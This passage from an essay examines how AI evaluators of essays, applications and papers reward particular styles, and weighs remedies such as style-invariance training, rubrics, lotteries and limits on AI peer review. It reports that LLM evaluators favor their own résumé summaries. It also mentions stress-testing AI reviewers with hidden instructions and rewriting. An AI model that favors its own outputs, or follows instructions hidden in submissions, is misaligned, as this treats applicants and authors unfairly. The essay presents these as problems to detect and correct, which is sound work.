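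Earlier applicants' choices may also harm later applicants. If most Indian applicants adopt an American style, employers will see fewer examples of good writing in any other style, and the next applicant will have more reason to conform.

### Which variety to protect

Someone who values variety because it helps solve problems should protect different methods and sources of information, but can accept identical headings and grammar. Someone who values it because it leads to discoveries has reason to protect unusual topics and approaches, even though most of them will fail. Neither has much reason to preserve a quirk of style that doesn't affect the ideas.

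Concern for a writer's voice is a reason to protect such quirks if the writer wants to keep them, but not to make people sound different. A dialect speaker who prefers to write standard English loses nothing by choosing to, but does lose something if it is the only way to get a fair score for an argument.

People who favor uniformity can still protect the variety that readers use, such as an unexpected hazard in a safety report or the details that distinguish one applicant from another. They would give up the rest for work that is easier to read and standards that outsiders can learn.

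Nguyen is concerned with variety in what people aim for, and proposes protecting it through "value federalism", by analogy with countries that make some laws nationally and others locally. Large groups would share precise goals where coordination matters most, as with vaccination rates, and leave other goals to communities and individuals. A state could then require one format for lab reports while letting each school decide what makes a good personal essay.

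## How to build and use evaluators that leave room for variety

A state that follows Nguyen's advice might let each school decide what makes a good personal essay, but that freedom would mean little if one evaluator marked every school's essays and rewarded the same kind of prose. Most proposed remedies are meant to rid the evaluator of its preferences, reduce the reward for gaming the evaluator, or reward variety directly. A remedy for one of these problems can make another worse.

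### Training an evaluator to ignore style

The most direct way to correct misplaced rewards is to train the evaluator on merit-preserving edits. A developer takes a text x that people have scored, makes a version x′ that differs only in form, and trains the evaluator f to keep this quantity small:

(f(x) − human score)² + λ × (f(x′) − f(x))².

The first term grows as the evaluator's score moves away from the human score. The second grows as the scores of the two versions move apart, and λ sets the weight of that difference. Suppose people gave an essay a 4, and the evaluator gives 3.8 to the original and 4.6 to a version with bullet points. With λ at 1, the total is 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.68. If training lowers the bulleted version's score to 3.9, the total falls to 0.05.

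The method needs competent people to confirm that each edit leaves quality unchanged, and it protects only against the kinds of edit in the training set. If λ is too large, the evaluator can also solve the task trivially by giving every essay a 3, since a constant score never reacts to style. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) therefore argues that a valid evaluator's score must also change when the thing it measures changes.

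Hedging shows why both conditions matter. Changing "the drug may reduce pain" to "the drug reduces pain" strengthens the claim, though it looks like a change of tone. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* says that an evaluator should detect the removal of a hedge when it checks whether a claim goes beyond its evidence. Training the evaluator to ignore all hedges would remove its preference for confident prose, but would also stop it from detecting exaggeration.

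Schools and employers that cannot train a model can test one with paired edits before they buy it. Some models may pass easily. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* cites an audit of 21 AI judges, covering roughly 541,000 judgments, which found that all of them had a negligible preference for length. But Soumik found a clear preference for length in some models, so buyers should test each model they consider on the kind of work it will grade.

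A passing result for one version of a model doesn't carry over to the next. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) examines the effects of replacing one AI judge with another and recommends that the operator first try the new judge on a fixed set of examples. If the new judge only adds half a point to every essay, the operator can subtract it. If the new judge ranks some essays in a different order, no conversion formula can restore the old ranking, and the operator has to score the work again. If the new judge can barely tell the essays apart, the operator shouldn't use its scores.

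### Two quick fixes for self-preference

Xu and colleagues, who found that models favor their own résumé summaries, tried two remedies that require no training. In one, they told the evaluator not to consider or infer whether a person or an AI had written the résumé. In the other, they took a majority vote among the evaluator and two small Llama models that showed little self-preference. For comparison, the last column of the table shows the calculated results of replacing the small models with two coin flips.

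| Evaluator | Self-preference before | With the instruction | With the vote | With two coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 30% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 79% | 30% | 23% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 29% | 36% |

The instruction takes almost no effort to add, but its effect varies widely. Even with it, GPT-4o would still choose its own summary about 80% of the time over another that was equal on the measured features.

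The vote worked better for all three models, but the coin flips show why this is less impressive than it looks. Two coins agree half the time and settle the vote, so the evaluator decides only when they split. This halves its self-preference, but also its ability to pick the better candidate, so an evaluator that was right 90% of the time would be right only 70% of the time. The small models beat the coins, perhaps because they leaned slightly toward the human summaries. Xu and colleagues report how far self-preference fell, but not how well the voting panel identified stronger candidates, which an employer would need to know before adopting it.

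When writing is not part of the job, an employer can avoid the problem by having the model extract facts, such as qualifications and years of experience, and scoring only those. A better-written summary then gets no extra points. However, the score misses any strength the employer did not think to list.

### Rubrics for more than one kind of good work

An evaluator can follow its rubric perfectly and still push everyone toward one approach if the rubric describes only one. The guidelines for the evaluations and datasets track at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, suggest different criteria for different types of contribution. A school could similarly write one rubric for essays that defend a single position in depth and another for essays that weigh several, score each essay with both, and keep the higher score. An essay that scored 5 and 2 would get a 5 instead of the average, 3.5.

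Taking the higher score tends to inflate grades because each essay gets two chances. If both scores contain independent random errors with a standard deviation of half a point, an essay that is equally good by both rubrics gains about 0.28 points on average. Students can also look for whichever rubric is easier to game. The school would have to check that the two rubrics are about equally demanding and collect human-scored examples for both.

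The way developers combine human ratings can also penalize unusual work. Suppose 25 people rate two stories from 1 to 5. All 25 give the first story a 4, while 15 give the second a 5 and 10 give it a 2. The averages are 4.0 and 3.8, so a model trained on averages learns to rank the first story higher, although 15 of the 25 raters preferred the second. A magazine that publishes only the top-scoring stories will keep choosing work that nobody dislikes over work that most readers love and some dislike.

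Small panels make such disagreement hard to see. If a population splits 60 to 40, three readers drawn from it at random will all agree about 28% of the time. According to Jiang and colleagues, developers often train models on datasets with only about three raters per item. In their tests, AI evaluators had trouble with answers of similar quality and with answers that divided people. The researchers worry that a model will favor one of several answers that people rate about equally, and that training other models on its scores will reinforce this preference.

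One remedy is to train the evaluator to predict the whole spread of ratings. The magazine could then reserve some places for stories that many readers would give a 5, or send divisive stories to an editor. Jiang and colleagues identified the problem but did not test such a system. It would also be expensive. Graduate students cost roughly 52 cents per grade in the caption experiment, so 25 ratings would come to about $13 per caption.

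### Combining judges who disagree

Averaging several evaluators' scores discourages gaming only if the evaluators reward different things, and AI models often reward the same things. This limits the benefit of the combined algorithm that Hedden and Raghavan favor. Pairing an AI evaluator with a human reader usually works better than adding a second AI, because a person is less likely to reward the phrases that the first AI scores highly. Averaging the two scores can then make studying a better way to raise the result than gaming.

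An institution could go further and count only the lower of the two scores, so that a high score from one judge is never enough. But this would penalize divisive work even more than averaging does. An original essay that gets a 5 from the teacher and a 3 from the machine would get a 3. Counting the higher score would protect that essay but also reward anyone who had learned to exploit the machine's scoring.

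When the two scores are far apart, an institution can have a second person read the essay and decide whether it is original or gamed, which avoids choosing between these rules in advance. Virginia Tech does this with application essays. Each disagreement adds to the cost, so an institution may be tempted to tolerate a wider gap between scores, and unusual essays would be the first to go without a second reader.

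Human judgments, however, contain a lot of random error. Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues, in *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review*, cite an average agreement of 0.17 between reviewers of journal manuscripts, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In one experiment they describe, researchers planted eight weaknesses in a paper, and reviewers found two on average. But people's errors differ from one another, so adding reviewers helps.

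### Drawing lots among near-equals

If scores are unreliable, an institution could admit the clearly best candidates, reject the clearly worst, and draw lots among the rest. In experiments that Baumann and colleagues cite, different reviewers would have rejected about half of the papers that NeurIPS accepted. Selection near the cut-off is therefore already partly random, though candidates don't have equal chances.

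A lottery for borderline papers can leave the total gain from gaming unchanged. Suppose a conference accepts every paper that scores above 5.5, and rewriting adds 0.45 points, the average gain in the experiment by Baumann and colleagues. Papers between 5.05 and 5.5 then move from certain rejection to certain acceptance. Suppose instead that the conference gives every paper between 5 and 6 a 50% chance. Rewriting then helps papers just below 5, which gain a 50% chance, and papers just below 6, whose chance rises from 50% to 100%. If papers are spread evenly over this range, twice as many benefit, each by half as much, so rewriting gains them the same number of places on average.

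Halving the prize would discourage gaming that takes weeks, but not a rewrite that costs 25 cents. The better argument for a lottery is that it tests the evaluator. Chance alone decides which papers in the lottery the conference accepts. If accepted papers that scored 5.1 later prove as useful as those that scored 5.9, the conference learns that the difference in score meant little. It also learns how useful some unusual papers are that a strict cut-off would have rejected.

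### Limiting AI to what people can check

Baumann and colleagues argue that today's AI systems should not write paper reviews. They argue that an automated reviewer must preserve the diversity of expert feedback and must not let authors easily raise their scores without improving the science, and that current systems fail both requirements. They are more open to AI help with tasks that people can quickly verify, such as finding formatting errors or invented references.

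One proposal sets three requirements for any AI system used in large-scale peer review. Organizers should attack the system before deployment, using simple rewriting as well as hidden instructions. They should show that it is accurate and raises few false alarms, since tools that look for errors in papers have had false positive rates of up to 35%. They should also publish the system's instructions, the model version and how the system fits into the review process.

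*Review Arcade* (2026) put papers through ten rounds of AI review and superficial editing. Scores rose for 36% of the papers, stayed the same for 42% and fell for 22%. The falls offer organizers little reassurance, because authors can discard a version that scores worse and submit the one that scores best. *Review Arcade* also reports that it is hard to tell gaming from real improvement in this setting, so an attack test should include people who rate the original and edited versions without knowing which is which.

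Limiting AI to checkable tasks wastes more of its ability as models improve. King and Worthington found AI reviews better than those of well-paid human experts, so a journal that used AI only to check references would lose a lot of good advice. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, suggests a more useful limit, where AI reviewers can help improve papers but deciding what to publish still needs an accountable editor and human reviewers the editor trusts.

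ICML tried something close to this in January 2026, when it offered authors feedback from a Google tool before the submission deadline. According to ICML, the tool gave feedback on about 4,500 papers, and only the authors saw it. If people then decide which papers to accept, following the tool's advice helps an author only if those people also think it improved the paper. The papers might still become more alike, because thousands of authors got advice from the same source.

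This separation depends on reviewers judging papers themselves. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of ICML 2026's rules for reviewers. One policy banned language models. The other let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish text, but not to assess a paper's strengths and weaknesses. In a later anonymous survey with 1,486 responses, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model anyway. Under the looser policy, 36.5% admitted at least one forbidden use. Many blamed their workload or were unsure what the rules allowed.

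The choice of policy made almost no difference to decisions. The conference accepted 27.0% of papers under the ban and 26.5% under the looser policy, and average scores were nearly identical. Reviews under the looser policy were 5.5% to 7% longer, and senior committee members rated them very slightly better. This is reassuring about limited AI help, but we can learn little from it about AI that judges papers, which neither policy allowed. Rule-breaking in both groups also made the comparison less clear.

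Two other 2026 trials come closer to meeting the requirements that Baumann and colleagues set. NeurIPS randomly assigns volunteer reviewers, paper by paper, to work alone, with open-ended help from a language model, or with more structured help. The committee members who assess the reviews don't know which kind they are reading. EMNLP, a conference on language technology, shows authors AI reviews only after they have replied to the human ones, and the AI plays no part in the decision. *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Peer Reviews at EMNLP 2026* (University of Texas at Austin, 2026) says the trial aims to compare the usefulness and factual accuracy of AI reviews. The public descriptions of both trials include no results yet. The results will cover the quality of reviews but not how authors adapt to AI reviewing, because authors wrote their papers before either experiment began.

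### Taking prose out of peer review

Kostakos (2026) argues in *Ignore the Writing* that AI has made fluent prose so easy to produce that reviewers should mostly stop judging it. Under this proposal, each submission would consist of a 1,500-word brief and an appendix of unlimited length.

Human reviewers would read the brief and decide whether the project is worthwhile, the approach is convincing, and the likely gains justify the effort. AI would check the appendix by recalculating the statistics, rerunning the code and querying the data again. Reviewers would see a checklist of the AI's results next to the brief, and a paper would have to pass both stages.

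Using programs to rerun a paper's analyses would remove much of the reward for model-like prose. A program that recalculates an average gets the same result however elegantly the paper describes it. Rerunning an analysis is also a better check than skimming the methods section. But it can't show that the data are genuine or that the authors asked the right question, and authors could design analyses to pass the checks. Baumann and colleagues note that even an AI assistant that checked papers against a list of submission requirements at NeurIPS in 2024 was helpful but could be gamed.

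The brief is still prose, and authors would work hard on it because so much would depend on it. Kostakos accepts that some reviewers would give it to a chatbot, but expects fewer to do so when they have only a short text to read and a few questions to answer. Kostakos also responds to the objection that a fixed format would make papers more alike, arguing that it would standardize only 1,500 words and free the appendix from judgments of style. That is plausible for the appendix, but thousands of authors would be competing to make the same kind of pitch in the briefs, and coaching and chatbots would have the most influence there.

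The proposal suits experiments better than philosophy or history. Kostakos would put an essay in the appendix as its author wrote it, and have the brief explain what it argues. But if the quality of the argument lies in the essay itself, reviewers who judge only the brief will miss it. There may also be nothing for a machine to rerun. Kostakos calls the proposal a provocation and leaves open who would audit the AI checkers. Nobody has tried the proposal, so a conference would do well to start with one small track.

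### Rewarding people for being different

These remedies reduce the pressure toward one style, but they don't give anyone a reason to depart from it. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, tested such a reason in two experiments. In the first, 200 people wrote short stories, and in the second, 400 people wrote pitches of 100 to 125 words for a digital camera. Half of each group had a chatbot, GPT-5 mini, beside the text editor and had to use it at least once.

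The researchers also varied what they promised to reward. Half of the writers read that only the most original submissions would earn a bonus. The others read that everyone who met a standard of technical quality, such as organization and clarity, would earn one. The researchers randomly assigned both the promised reward and access to the chatbot.

Among people with the chatbot, those promised a reward for originality wrote more varied camera pitches on six of seven measures based on embeddings. The stories also tended to be more varied, but that difference could have been due to chance. The promise made less difference for people without the chatbot. It did not fully offset the effect of AI, since people with the chatbot still produced more similar work than people without it on most measures.

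The extra variety seems to have come from people's own writing. Most participants with the chatbot asked it for at least one full draft. Jo and Raghavan measured how much of the final text matched the chatbot's wording, excluding wording from the person's own request. For the camera pitches, the median was 67% among people promised a reward for originality and 87% among the others. Story writers in the originality group spent up to 50% longer writing requests to the chatbot but gained little from it.

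The more original pitches scored slightly lower on technical quality, as graded by another AI model. But the pitches were still more varied when Jo and Raghavan compared only those with the same quality score, so the variety was not just a side effect of worse writing.

In the experiment, the originality bonus was a contest, whereas the quality bonus was open to everyone, so competition alone may have made some people try something different. This matters little for a magazine, where writers already compete, but a teacher who adds a line about originality to an ordinary rubric will probably see a weaker effect.

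### Can people game a reward for originality?

Jo and Raghavan did not test this and never scored anyone's originality. After the experiments, they paid every writer the same bonus, $1 for a story and 50 cents for a pitch. Participants didn't know this while writing, so the results show how people respond to the promise of a reward, not what they would do after several rounds of learning what the scorer counts as original.

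A scorer that measured only how little a pitch resembles the others would be easy to fool, because writers could raise their score by adding an irrelevant paragraph. An AI evaluator asked to rate originality from 1 to 5 could instead reward everyone for the same signs of creativity. Varied vocabulary could pass for varied ideas, as it did with the college essays that Moon and colleagues studied.

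An advantage of basing rewards on what other people submit is that a trick earns less as more people use it. Suppose 20 students split 8, 6, 4 and 2 among four arguments, and for each argument their teacher divides 10 bonus points equally among the students who use it. Students in the largest group get 1.25 points each, but one who switches to the smallest group gets about 3.3. If a video then persuades ten students to use a fifth argument, they get only 1 point each. By contrast, an evaluator with a fixed preference for headings rewards them just as much when everyone uses them.

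This protection works only if someone groups the essays by argument and recognizes the same idea in different words. It is therefore safer to have people judge which differences count, and to offer the reward only for work that already meets a quality standard. An AI evaluator could help by sorting submissions into groups if it receives them together.

A reward for variety may be unfair even if nobody can fool it. A student who sincerely holds the most common view would lose points for it, and might learn to argue for a different one. A short story contest can accept this unfairness, but a history exam shouldn't, and a safety inspector should never have a reason to report an unusual hazard instead of the obvious one.

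### Measuring variety before and after

An institution that wants to know whether its evaluator narrows people's work has to start before it introduces the evaluator. It should keep a sample of earlier submissions, with the writers' permission, and compare them with later responses to the same task. It also needs a comparison group, since chatbots may be making everyone's writing more alike at the same time. If some schools adopt the evaluator and others don't, then

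effect on similarity = change in schools with the evaluator − change in schools without it.

Suppose average similarity rises from 0.50 to 0.56 in the first group and from 0.50 to 0.54 in the second. The evaluator's apparent effect is 0.02, a third of the 0.06 rise that a before-and-after comparison of the first group would show. The estimate is more convincing if the state chooses at random which schools switch first.

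Jo and Raghavan's methods would be useful for measuring variety. They used several embedding models as well as measures based on wording, because no single number captures variety. They also avoided the common mistake of treating each pair of writers as separate evidence, which makes a result look more certain than it is because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of writers. Instead, they left out one writer at a time and recalculated the average to see how much it depended on each person. An institution should also have human readers count the ideas, since embeddings can rate texts as similar because they share a format, even when their arguments differ.

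The audit should cover all submissions, including those the institution rejects. If submissions stay varied but accepted work becomes more alike, the evaluator's choices are the likely cause. If submissions also become more alike, people are probably adapting to the evaluator. Comparing results across groups of writers, such as dialect speakers, would show who is giving up the most. The institution should also decide beforehand which kinds of variety it wants to keep, or it will be tempted to dismiss whatever the audit finds.

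### What to tell the people being judged

Every institution also has to decide how much to reveal about its evaluator. Secrecy leaves people guessing. Applicants, for example, described themselves as more analytical when an AI was assessing them, though nobody had shown that the AI rewarded this. Secrecy also favors people who can pay a coach. But if the institution publishes the exact rules, everyone can tailor their work to them.

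In the example of the student with ten hours, if phrases earn less than study, a student who overrates them has reason to go back to studying after learning the truth. If phrases earn more, learning this draws honest students away from studying. Disclosure therefore helps only when the evaluator is hard to game, which is a good reason to fix the evaluator before explaining it.

Keeping a bad evaluator secret does little to stop authors from tailoring their work to it, because they can practice on any model they have. Li and colleagues found that abstracts rewritten for one AI reviewer often scored higher with a different one. Baumann and colleagues want organizers to publish the evaluator's exact instructions. This would make practice more effective, but it would also let outsiders find faults that the organizers had missed.

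A sensible compromise is to tell everyone what the evaluator measures, what part people play in the decision, and which features did not affect the score in tests. If true, a statement such as "Adding headings does not raise your score" would spare students wasted effort and keep coaches from selling that advice. The institution could give independent auditors full access but keep its test examples private from developers, who could otherwise train a model to pass them. Xu and colleagues similarly want employers to disclose AI screening and their safeguards, and suggest that outside auditors measure self-preference.

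The European Union's AI Act will require some of this. Under the Act, most AI systems that help decide admissions, evaluate students' learning, or filter and evaluate job applicants are high-risk. Their developers will have to meet standards of accuracy and robustness. Schools and employers will have to assign people to oversee the systems, and tell students and applicants when a system is helping to make a decision about them. Anyone significantly affected by such a decision will be able to ask what role the system played.

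These high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2, 2027 for education and hiring. Since February 2, 2025, a separate ban has applied to AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Peer review is not on the high-risk list. The Act also does not require anyone to check whether essays or applications are growing more alike, so auditing for variety would remain voluntary even after 2027.
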